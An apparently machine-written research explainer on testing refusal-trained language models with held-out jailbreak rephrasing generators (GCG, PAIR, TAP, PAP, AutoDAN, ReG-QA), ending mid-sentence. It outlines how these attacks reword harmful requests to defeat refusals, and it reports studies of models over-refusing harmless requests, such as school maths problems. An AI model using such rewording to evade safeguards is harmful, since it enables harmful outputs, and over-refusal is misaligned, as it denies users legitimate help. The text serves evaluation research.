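# Held-out rephrasing generators as a test of refusal training claims

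## Refusal training, automated rephrasing and the claim being tested

A held-out generator test checks language models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers often produce part of the training data with an automated procedure that rewords each plain harmful request many times, and they train the model to decline every version. The trained model then tends to refuse most further rewordings from the same procedure. It may have learned to recognise harmful requests however they are worded, or it may have learned to recognise the procedure's writing style. A held-out generator test is meant to distinguish these explanations by rewording the requests with a different procedure, whose output was not used in training.

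### What refusal training does

Refusal training is any training meant to make a model decline harmful requests. Without it, models do not reliably refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a study of needless refusals, reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and that OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them. In the simplest form of the training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until the refusal becomes its likely answer. In other forms, people or a second model rate the model's answers, and the training makes the preferred answers more likely.

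*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them, describes the outcome of refusal training as a "refusal mechanism", in which the model identifies a request as harmful and refuses to carry it out. A held-out generator test examines whether the model does identify harm, which this description presupposes. The training rewards a refusal regardless of which feature of the request triggered it.

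Refusal training works well on plain requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) notes that current leading models reliably decline to help with weapons synthesis or fraud. The training works less reliably when someone rewords the request, for instance by putting it in a story or an academic question. A prompt that gets a model past its refusals in this way is called a jailbreak.

### Why developers reword the training data

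The obvious remedy is to include reworded requests in the training data, but public datasets from a few years ago contained few of them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counted the distinct wording tricks in several collections. Prompts that real users had written to get past chatbots' refusals averaged 6.26 tricks each, while a sample from HH-RLHF, a widely used safety dataset, averaged 1.77. The same project released a training set of 262,000 prompts with responses, containing harmful requests in both plain and reworded form and harmless requests that resemble them. Training on only plain or only reworded requests also improved the model's handling of the other kind, but training on both protected it best.

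Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, so developers automate it. *INSEP* (2026), a defence against editing a model to remove its refusals, starts from 1,627 harmful prompts. A small open model with 7 billion parameters writes three paraphrases of each prompt and also translates each into another language and back. A filter keeps a rewording only if one model rates it as equivalent in meaning to the original and another classifies it as still unsafe. The pool grows to 5,056 prompts, but the additions only reword the original requests, and they all come from the same model.

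Other projects use more varied rewording. *MAGIC* (2026) takes part of its training data from SorryBench, a benchmark that applies 20 strategies, such as role-play and persuasion, to 440 plain prompts to produce 8,800 reworded ones. In a later phase, an attacking model rewrites another 15,000 harmful prompts during training.

The seed request is the plain request that goes into such a procedure. A rephrasing generator is the whole procedure, including its rewriting model, instructions, search method and filter. The generator in *INSEP* therefore includes the translation step, the model that writes the paraphrases and both filtering models.

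### Five common generators

Researchers built the best-known rephrasing generators as attacks, to find prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial training means training a model on the inputs an attack produces so that it learns to withstand the attack. It counts here as one kind of refusal training.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text, to the unchanged seed request. It fixes a target string t, the opening of a compliant answer, and swaps the appended tokens step by step to minimise −log f(t | x), where f(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to t after reading the prompt x. This requires access to the model's internals and is slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model. The appended string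 is usually gibberish, so GCG is a rephrasing method only in a loose sense.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to attack another. The attacker writes a version of the request, reads the target's reply, and revises the wording after each refusal, aiming to succeed in as few queries as possible. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the method, stresses that it needs no access to either model's internals and that its prompts remain readable prose.

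TAP (Tree-of-Attacks with Pruning) applies the same idea with a branching search. At each step, the attacker writes several revisions, and the procedure drops the unpromising ones and continues from the rest. A second language model judges whether an attempt has worked, as *StruQ* (2024) explains when it adapts TAP to a different kind of attack.

PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) uses a language model to rewrite the seed request once for each of a set of strategies drawn from the psychology of persuasion. The HarmBench version uses five strategies. PAP's rewordings can be static, meaning that they are generated once and reused on any model, whereas PAIR and TAP produce adaptive rewordings, revising them in response to the tested model's replies.

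AutoDAN starts with handwritten jailbreak templates and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. In each round, it scores a population of prompts, keeps the best for the next round, and fills the remaining places by recombining and altering prompts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran it for 100 rounds of 256 prompts each, keeping the top 12 unchanged each time.

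### Measuring success

The usual measure of an attack, and so of a defence, is the attack success rate (ASR). For N rewordings x₁, …, x_N of a seed request q, Mazeika and colleagues define it in effect as

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ), q)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response to the i-th rewording and J is the judge, a classifier or language model that returns 1 if the response contains the harmful content and 0 if it does not. This is a share of attempts. Many papers report a share of seed requests instead. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues set out, the attacker gets up to K responses for each of n seed requests, and a seed request counts as a success if any one response passes the judge:

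ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J = 1 for at least one of the K responses to request i]

The two versions can differ greatly for the same model. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts, so an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. One of the attacks translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its average success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model assessed the content of the answers. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

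Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score to deal with hollow successes of this kind. A judge model answers three questions about each response, and the answers combine as

SR = (1 − r)(c + s − 2)/8

Here r is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, while c and s rate how convincing and how specific the response is, each from 1 to 5. The sum of the two ratings runs from 2 to 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score between 0 and 1. A response that is not a refusal, with c = 4 and s = 3, scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. Souly and colleagues checked the score against 1,361 responses that paid raters had graded. On a scale from 0 to 1, counting every response without a refusal phrase as a full success gave scores that averaged 0.48 above the human grades, compared with 0.01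 above for the StrongREJECT rubric.

The rubric is still in use. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) asks its judge the same three questions and adds an instruction never to refuse, because a judge that declines to grade harmful text invalidates the measurement.

HarmBench's judge counts a model's clear attempt to comply as a successful attack, even if the resulting code, for example, has errors. This is arguably the better rule for measuring refusal, since a model that tries and fails has not refused. The StrongREJECT score comes closer to measuring how useful the answer would be to someone who meant harm.

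### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Claims about refusal training therefore also need an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Models with higher safety scores tend to over-refuse more. *Blind Refusal* cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal rates across 32 leading systems, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

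The usual measure of how often models refuse safe prompts is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, all of which share vocabulary with unsafe prompts. One asks for the best way to gut a fish. Another 200 prompts are safe ones edited slightly to make them unsafe, so that a model cannot do well overall by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

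XSTest has become easy for newer models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, with little room left to tell models apart. XSTest's prompts are also all single plain questions, with none in the style of the rewordings used in refusal training. A model could therefore refuse every harmless request written in that style and still pass XSTest.

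### The claim and its two explanations

The claim is usually that a model "is now robust to rephrasing". Suppose a developer trains a model on the output of one generator, the training generator. The developer then rewords 200 new seed requests with the same generator and finds that the attack success rate (ASR) has dropped from 60% to 5%. The model cannot have passed this same-generator test by memorising the seed requests, because they are new.

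One explanation of the result is that the model now recognises the harmful request despite the rewording, in which case the claim is true or close to it. The other is that the model has learned the generator's style. Generators tend to have habits, such as favouring a particular framing or length, or opening with a justification. A habit is a style cue if it marks the generator's output whether or not the request is harmful. If nearly all the reworded prompts in the training data called for a refusal, the model could have done almost as well in training by refusing every prompt with the cue as by understanding the request.

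The same-generator test cannot distinguish between these explanations because every prompt in it has the same cues as the training data. Testing more seed requests would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't help tell the explanations apart. The difference matters in real use because people who want harmful answers don't have to use the developer's generator.

In a held-out generator test, the developer rewords the same seed requests with a generator whose output was not used in training or in model selection (choosing among candidate versions of the model). The developer then compares ASR on these reworded requests with and without the refusal training. ASR should fall substantially under the held-out generator as well if the model has learned to recognise harmful requests, but hardly move if it has learned only the training generator's style. Results in between are likely, since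 a model can learn some of each. How much any result proves depends on how much the two generators differ.

Adversarial training can work much better against the attack it was built around than against another. Mazeika and colleagues built their adversarial training method, R2D2, around GCG. Compared with a similar model trained without it, R2D2 cut GCG's success rate from 69.5% to 5.5%, but PAIR's only from 58.8% to 48.0%.

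## How a model can learn a rewriter's style instead of the harmful request

If the generator's style cues nearly always occur with refusals in the training data, training can produce a gap like the one between R2D2's results on GCG and on PAIR, even when the procedure contains no mistakes.

### Why a style cue lowers the training loss

In its supervised form, refusal training minimises a loss with two terms. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write it in effect as

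L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer)

where ℓ is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the target response, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the harmful requests. Harm enters this formula only through the choice of which prompts go into which sum. Any feature of a prompt that separates the two groups will help to reduce the loss.

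Suppose a developer rewords the harmful requests with a generator and takes the harmless ones from an ordinary instruction dataset. The generator opens most of its rewordings with, say, a sentence about the writer's profession, and few prompts in the instruction dataset open that way. Each training step on a reworded request makes the model more likely to refuse prompts that share its features, including both the harmful content and the opening. The harmful content varies between prompts but the opening hardly does, so the updates that concern the opening reinforce one another. The opening alone may soon be enough to make the model refuse.

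Once a model reliably refuses a prompt because of a cue such as the rewriter's style, further training on that prompt teaches it little. If p is the model's probability of refusing, the derivative of −log p with respect to the log-odds of refusing is −(1 − p). The size of this training signal is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. A cue that raises p from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore cuts the signal fiftyfold, whether or not the model has recognised the harmful request. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains shortcuts in refusal training through two ideas from wider research on neural networks. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to pick up simple features before complex ones. Gradient starvation occurs when a feature learned early leaves too little training signal for the model to learn a slower one.

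We can't tell from this argument which rule a particular model will learn. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about fraud and weapons, so a model may recognise a harmful request as easily as an opening sentence. The generator's style also stops being a useful cue for refusal if the developer puts harmless requests through the same generator and trains the model to answer them.

### The marks that language models leave

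Language models leave consistent patterns in what they write. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right on 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two models to distinguish, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%, depending on the pair.

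To find where the marks are, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
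| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Some of the marks are stock phrases, such as GPT-4o's "certainly" and "overall", but the results for paraphrase and translation suggest that others lie in what a model mentions and how much detail it gives. A developer who deletes a generator's stock phrases, or runs its output through a second paraphraser, therefore probably won't remove every mark.

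Related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier identified which of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had written a text 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When a single model used two different sampling methods (rules for picking each next word), the classifier did little better than chance at telling which method had produced a text. A model can also pick up another model's distinguishing marks by training on its responses. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on responses from Meta's Llama and another on responses from Google's Gemma, and a classifier distinguished the two copies' outputs 98.9% of the time.

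These texts were answers to questions, whereas a rephrasing generator rewrites someone else's request. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, studied a closer case with the models of that time. They trained a classifier to recognise seven authors (six language models and one group of human writers), then had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts. One paraphrase cut the classifier's score by 57.1% when the original author counted as the right answer, but by only 6.9% when ChatGPT did. The paraphrases kept most of the content but had moved towards ChatGPT's style. A second and a third paraphrase made little further difference.

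Rewriting also makes texts more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish human writing from before ChatGPT's release, including Reddit stories and scientific papers. The meaning barely changed, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original. But the variance in writing complexity across texts fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. Requests from many different writers could become more uniform in the same way if a single generator reworded them.

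Detectable marks show that a refusal-trained model could have used the shortcut, but they do not show that it did. A classifier that identifies a text's source has to use the source's marks because nothing else in the text helps, whereas a refusal-trained model can also use the harmful request.

### Models that did take a shortcut

Xue and colleagues present evidence that refusal training can attach refusals to harmless features. They study refusal triggers, which they define as the wording of a harmful training request that remains after someone removes the parts that express harmful intent. For instance, a request for help with a fake testimonial video leaves behind the harmless act of creating a video and a general appeal for help. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the harm from each training request, and they kept the result only if GPT-4o would then answer it. GPT-4o also rewrote each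 trigger at three levels of distance. Level 1 kept all the content and changed the words, level 2 could drop one element, and level 3 could drop several.

The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had already been removed. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training with α at 0.2, it refused 71.4% of them, 70.6% of the level 1 versions, 64.3% at level 2 and 45.4% at level 3. All of these requests were harmless, and the model refused them less often the further they were from the training data. In a related experiment with Llama 2, the harmless requests that the trained model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

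The model refused almost as often at level 1, where the wording changes but the content stays the same, as it did on the original triggers. It had therefore mostly associated refusal with harmless subjects and actions, and much less with exact phrasing. This is a different shortcut from learning a rewriter's style. Some of the refusals also look indiscriminate. When the harmless half of the training data was Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the same Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems, which can have little in common with harmful requests.

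Changing the training data produced firmer evidence for this account. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, so that the same wording also appeared with helpful answers. Refusals fell to 1% on the maths problems and from 57.2% to 21.1% on a set of everyday requests. However, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one set of harmful requests. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by their stock phrases, so all of these rates are approximate.

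Liu and colleagues examined another harmless feature, the chat template, the fixed markers that a chat system puts around each message. They gave supervised refusal training to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On one set of harmful requests, the trained model responded safely 99.0% of the time with the template and 77.7% without it. Averaged over three test sets, the template changed this rate by 1.2 percentage points before training and 12.8 after.

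With reinforcement learning in place of supervised training, the same model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.7% to 74.3%. The template's effect grew during the first 40 training steps and then shrank, while refusals of harmless requests kept rising until about step 100. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model switching shortcuts, from the template to sensitive keywords. The pattern doesn't hold for every model they tested. For a small Qwen3 model, the template made an average difference of 13.8 points before any refusal training and 13.5 after reinforcement learning, so the training cannot have created that dependence.

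Safety guards, the classifiers that check a chat model's responses for harm, may learn a shortcut from imbalanced training data, treating refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training guards. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". They then added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses, leaving the harmful content in place. For 37.7% of these responses, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of a guard trained on WildGuardMix from harmful to unharmful. Neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses had rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates for neutral sentences. The guards differ in more than their data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the effect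 was larger for the guard with more imbalanced data, as expected if guards learn this shortcut.

Detectors of machine-written text also depend on surface cues. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort news articles into four classes by how much of the writing GPT-4o had done. It was right 98% of the time on new articles of the same kind. Its accuracy dropped to 77% when the test set also included versions reworded once by DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and to 67% when twice-reworded versions were added. On rewordings by GPT-5.1 it was 62%. The same classifier scored 94% on articles written with Claude Sonnet 4, so many of its cues must have been common to both models, and paraphrasing disturbed them. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier relied heavily on surface cues of the specific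 generator is therefore probably too narrow.

The same experiment included a small test on a held-out generator, and the result was fairly encouraging. After Zhao and colleagues added DIPPER's rewordings to the training data, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on DIPPER's single rewordings in the test set, and from 62% to 87% on GPT-5.1's, which the classifier had never trained on. So training on one generator can teach a classifier more than that generator's style. Results for jailbreaks are less favourable. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on models' internal states to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. These classifiers often did worse than guessing on attack methods left out of their training.

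The shortcuts in these studies were based on topics, templates and stock phrases. None of the experiments isolated a rephrasing generator's style as the trigger for a refusal, so whether a given model has learned such a style still has to be tested.

### The gap between generated and real prompts

The problem also has a mathematical form, in terms of risk, which in machine learning means average loss. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from a robust loss

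ℓ_rob(x, y; θ) = max over δ in Δ of 𝓛(p_θ(y | x + δ))

Here x is a prompt, y a response and θ the model's parameters. The term δ is a small change to the prompt's numerical representation, from a permitted set Δ, so the robust loss is the worst result that any permitted change can produce. Two averages of this loss matter:

R_pop(θ) = average of ℓ_rob over the true distribution q of prompts and responses

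R_emp(θ) = average of ℓ_rob over the training set

Developers care about the population robust risk but can only minimise the empirical robust risk. Hu and colleagues distinguish optimisation error, which arises when training fails to find the worst change δ to a given prompt, from approximation error, which arises when the training set covers the true distribution poorly. They argue that existing adversarial training deals with optimisation error and neglects approximation error, which would explain why a model can withstand an elaborate optimised string and still answer the same request in the past tense.

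Now suppose that the training prompts come from a generator. Let R_surrogate be the average robust loss over everything the generator could produce. The total gap then splits into two parts:

R_pop − R_emp = (R_pop − R_surrogate) + (R_surrogate − R_emp)

The first part exists because real people phrase requests differently from the generator, so a test that uses the same generator misses it. The second part exists because the training set is a finite sample of the generator's output. This part tends to shrink as the sample grows, and a same-generator test can reveal it.

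Hu and colleagues give a bound on the first part, in support of Distributional Adversarial Training, their method of training on generated prompts. The bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q,

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set A of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The theorem considers only harmful responses y, and it makes two assumptions. The robust loss always lies between −M and M, and the distance between the real and the generated prompts for a response y, averaged over these responses, is at most ε. Then

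|R_pop − R_surrogate| ≤ 2Mε

Both risks average over the same harmful responses and differ only in the prompts paired with each response. The gap between the risks is therefore at most the average, over responses, of the gap between the expected losses on real and generated prompts. For any function with values between −M and M, the expectations under P and Q differ by at most 2M · TV(P, Q). Applying this to each response and averaging gives the bound 2Mε.

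The bound would be reassuring if ε were known to be small, but Hu and colleagues assume its value rather than measure it. Without a measurement, the theorem is not very informative. Two averages of a loss between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M, so at ε = 1 the bound adds no information.

ε is hard to measure because nobody has a complete record of how people phrase harmful requests. Even with good samples, two prompts rarely match word for word, so counting exact matches would put the distance near 1 for two samples from the same source.

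A classifier can show that the distance is large, but not that it is small, because a better classifier might separate texts that this one can't. On an equal mix of texts from P and Q, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1. Sun and colleagues' classifier had an accuracy of 97.2% on the pair of chat models that was hardest to separate, so the distance between those models is at least about 0.94. If generated requests differed from real ones by as much as those models' answers differ from each other, the bound would allow 94% of the largest possible gap.

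A large ε doesn't prove that a model will fail, either. If the differences between real and generated prompts don't affect a model's output, it has no gap at any value of ε. The value of ε limits how large the gap can be, but the actual size depends on what the model has learned.

### An invented example with two learners

The figures in this example are invented. Generator A puts a style cue in 95% of its rewordings, and held-out generator B puts it in 15%. The style learner refuses a request if the cue is present and answers it otherwise. The harm learner refuses 90% of harmful requests, whatever their wording, and 3% of harmless ones. Every answer to a harmful request counts as a successful attack.

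| | Style learner | Harm learner |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on harmful requests reworded by A | 5% | 10% |
| ASR on harmful requests reworded by B | 85% | 10% |
| Refusals of harmless requests reworded by A | 95% | 3% |
| Refusals of harmless requests reworded by B | 15% | 3% |

A developer who trains on A's output and runs only the same-generator test will choose the style learner, because its 5% is better than the other model's 10%. But the style learner is a much worse model, because it answers 85% of harmful requests phrased in B's style and refuses nearly all harmless requests phrased in A's style.

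Training can favour the style learner. Suppose that half of the training prompts are harmful requests reworded by A and half are ordinary harmless prompts, 1% of which contain the cue by chance. The style learner is wrong on 5% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones, or 3% overall. The harm learner is wrong on 10% and 3%, or 6.5% overall.

The bound is tight for the style learner in this example. If a successful attack scores ½ and a refusal scores −½, then M is ½ and the bound becomes ε. If the two generators differ only in how often they use the cue, the distance between them is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. The style learner's ASR differs by exactly 80 points between A and B, the most the bound allows, and the harm learner's ASR is the same for both.

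Any developer would notice a pure style learner, because it would answer every harmful request in its plain form. Training data usually includes plain requests too, so a model is more likely to learn a mixture of the style and the harmful request. Such a model might always refuse when the cue is present and recognise half of the harmful requests when the cue is absent. Its ASR would then be 42.5% on B's rewordings but 2.5% on A's, which is lower than that of either of the other two learners.

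Even the pure style learner refuses some of B's rewordings, but only because B shares a cue with A. Its ASR on B is 85%, which is 15 points below the 100% of a model with no refusal training that answered everything. If B used the cue in 60% of its rewordings, the style learner's ASR would be 40%, and the developer might mistake the 60-point drop for partial recognition of harm.

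## Deciding which rephrasing generators count as different

A held-out generator test proves little if the held-out generator rephrases prompts in mostly the same ways as the training generator. Generators with different names can use the same method, so developers have to compare them part by part.

### The parts of a generator

A full description of a rephrasing generator includes its seed requests, rewriting model, instructions or list of strategies, search method, feedback and output filter. The seed requests are technically an input to the generator, but they affect its output as much as anything else does. Feedback can come from the target model's replies, a judge that scores those replies, or both.

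These parts vary across three published generators. Hu and colleagues generate training prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of writing from left to right. They give the model a compliant answer to a harmful request, and it fills in prompts that could have led to that answer. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, describe a Google DeepMind method called ReG-QA (Response Guided Question Augmentation), which also works backwards from answers but uses ordinary language models. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, paraphrased known attacks with a single model to test a keyword filter.

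| Part | Diffusion generator (Hu and colleagues) | ReG-QA (Addepalli and colleagues) | Paraphraser (Maiorano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed requests | HarmBench's training requests | 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark | 60 attack templates |
| Rewriting model | LLaDA-8B | One model without safety training for answers, GPT-4o for questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Instructions | None; the model completes a prompt for a fixed answer | Write questions that fit a given answer | Keep the intent, change the wording, avoid trigger words |
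| Search | 1,000 samples per request | About 1,000 questions per request | Five variants per template |
| Feedback from the target | Its replies, scored by a judge | None | None |
| Filter | Keeps the 16 best-scoring prompts per request | Keeps long, harmful answers and drops near-duplicate questions | None, apart from a manual check of 15 variants |

The filter can change a generator a great deal. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 best of the 1,000 samples for each request and another on the 16 worst. Both training sets came from the same rewriting model, seed requests and sampling method. When the two models were matched for how often they complied with harmless requests, robustness was 78% for the first and 39% for the second.

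A single line of instructions can also matter. Maiorano told the paraphraser to avoid the original's trigger words, which is a way to get past a keyword filter. Addepalli and colleagues ran a plain paraphraser for comparison and asked it only for ten diverse versions of each question. A short summary would probably describe both methods as "paraphrasing", although only Maiorano's aims at evasion.

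### Levels of holding out

The more parts a developer changes between training and testing, the more alternative explanations a good result rules out. The levels below run from weakest to strongest, and each normally includes the changes from the levels above it. A "low ASR" is one well below that of the same model without the refusal training.

| Level | What a low ASR rules out | What could still explain it |
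|---|---|---|
| New samples | Memorised prompts | Memorised requests, or any habit of the generator |
| New seed requests | Memorised requests | Any habit of the generator |
| New rewriting model | Reliance on one model's phrasing | Familiar strategies |
| New strategies | Reliance on particular framings | Features that the search method favours |
| New search method | Reliance on what one kind of search selects | General signs of an attempt at evasion |
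| A source that does not try to defeat refusals | Reliance on signs of evasion | Cues that the new source happens to share with the training data |

New samples from the same generator and seed requests test little more than memory. Running new seed requests through that generator gives the same-generator test. Changing the rewriting model removes many of its stock phrases and formatting habits, especially if the new model comes from another family, since Sun and colleagues found related models harder to tell apart. However, the framings requested in the instructions remain. If both generators present requests as fiction, the model trained to refuse may simply have learned to refuse fiction.

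The search method matters because it selects among rewordings. A search that revises a prompt after every refusal may favour long prompts with several layers of justification, whatever strategies it starts with. A method that writes each prompt only once has no revision step to push prompts in that direction.

Even generators with different strategies and search methods usually share the goal of getting past refusals, so their prompts may share features such as elaborate scene-setting or an unusual amount of explanation. A model could learn to refuse anything that looks like an attempt at evasion. This would be useful against attackers, but it would not help with a harmful request phrased in ordinary but unfamiliar wording. Testing for this weakness requires rephrasings from a source that isn't trying to get past refusals.

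The ordering is a guide and not a strict ranking, because a generator can have a new search method with the old strategies, or new strategies with the old rewriting model. A test with such a generator rules out less than its highest-ranked new part suggests, so the developer should list the parts that stayed the same.

Some evidence supports ranking a change of strategy above a change of rewriting model. Addepalli and colleagues replaced both of ReG-QA's models with versions of Google's Gemini and removed some of its filters. The share of seed requests with at least one successful attack on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, fell from 91% to 86% or 88%, depending on the filters. Plain paraphrasing with GPT-4o, the model that writes ReG-QA's questions, reached only 53%. Changing the generator's strategy therefore made much more difference than changing its models. However, these figures measure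 attack strength against a target that was not trained on either generator's output, so they do not directly measure how well refusals carry over.

### PAIR, TAP and the versions of PAP

TAP extends PAIR by adding branching and pruning to its cycle of attempts and revisions. With a single branch and no pruning, TAP is essentially PAIR. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, accordingly groups the two methods under "attacker-LLM refinement".

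Published results also suggest that PAIR and TAP find similar weaknesses. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, reports attack success rates for 31 models and defences, each tested on 40 harmful requests. Across those 31 entries, PAIR's success rates correlate at 0.96 with TAP's, compared with 0.62 with GCG's. None of the defences was built around PAIR, so this is only indirect evidence about a PAIR-trained model.

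TAP is thus a weak held-out test for a model trained on PAIR's output. A low ASR on TAP would add little evidence beyond a low ASR on PAIR, but a high ASR would be informative because a model that fails on such a similar generator has probably learned something very narrow.

Two generators with the same name can also differ. HarmBench replaced the closed rewriting models in some attacks with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, so its version of PAIR differs from one that uses a closed model. Its PAIR and TAP share this rewriting model, which makes them even more similar than they already are by design.

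PAP varies still more between versions. HarmBench's version gives the rewriting model five strategies in its prompt, so the model needs no special fine-tuning. *MIXAT* draws on all 40 of PAP's strategies for its training data. If a developer trained on the 40-strategy version and tested on HarmBench's, the test could contain a new rewriting model but no new strategy. Tehabsim and colleagues avoid part of this confusion by counting three PAP variants, separated by generator, among their twelve attack families. A claim to have held out PAP is incomplete unless it specifies the strategies and the generator.

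### A source that does not try to defeat refusals

ReG-QA is the clearest published example of the strongest level. A model without safety training writes many answers to a harmful seed request, and a second model then writes questions that each answer would fit. Neither model is instructed to evade refusals, and the procedure does not use the target model during generation. This produces many ordinary-looking questions related to the seed request. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated them more natural and direct than the prompts of several established attacks for 96% of the seed requests.

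Addepalli and colleagues tried about 1,000 questions per seed request and counted a request as a success if at least one question worked. ReG-QA succeeded on 82% of seed requests with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-3.5, compared with 41% and 66% for plain paraphrasing. For these two models, a question counted only if it drew a harmful reply in at least three of four attempts, so one-off harmful replies do not explain the result.

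The number of questions matters for interpreting these rates. In a separate test on GPT-4o, at least one question succeeded for 89% of the seed requests, at least ten for 68%, and at least 100 for only 8%. On average, about 36 of the 1,000 natural questions worked (3.6%), and the model refused or safely answered the rest. But it had almost always refused the seed requests themselves, with a success rate of 3% even after 100 attempts at each, so its refusals depended to some extent on wording, even when nobody had designed the wording to defeat them.

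PAIR's prompts also seem to depend more on their exact wording than ReG-QA's do. When a defence replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 21%, while ReG-QA's fell only from 95% to 84%. This kind of difference is more relevant to a held-out test than a difference in vocabulary, because it concerns how the prompts affect a model.

Using ReG-QA as a held-out generator is complicated because its questions pick up details from the answers, so they may ask for something narrower than the seed request or slightly different from it. The judge assessed each reply against the new question, not the seed, so a model could fail because the request changed rather than the wording. Addepalli and colleagues checked how close the questions stayed to the seeds with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical texts. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was still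 close to 80% for questions with a similarity of at least 0.7, but it declined as they required closer matches. A developer should check that each question still asks for the harmful content of the seed, and discard the ones that don't.

### Measuring the distance between two generators

Comparing the generators' parts shows what a developer changed, but not how much the output changed. To measure that, the developer can train a classifier to tell the two generators' rewordings apart. Both generators should reword the same seed requests, or the classifier may learn topics instead of style. For the same reason, all rewordings of a given seed should go together into either the training set or the test set. As a control, the developer can train the same kind of classifier on two batches from one generator, and its accuracy should be about 50%.

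The classifier's accuracy sets a lower limit on the total variation distance between the generators, but this measure saturates quickly. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell any two of their chat models apart almost perfectly, so changing only the rewriting model could bring the distance close to its maximum.

Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

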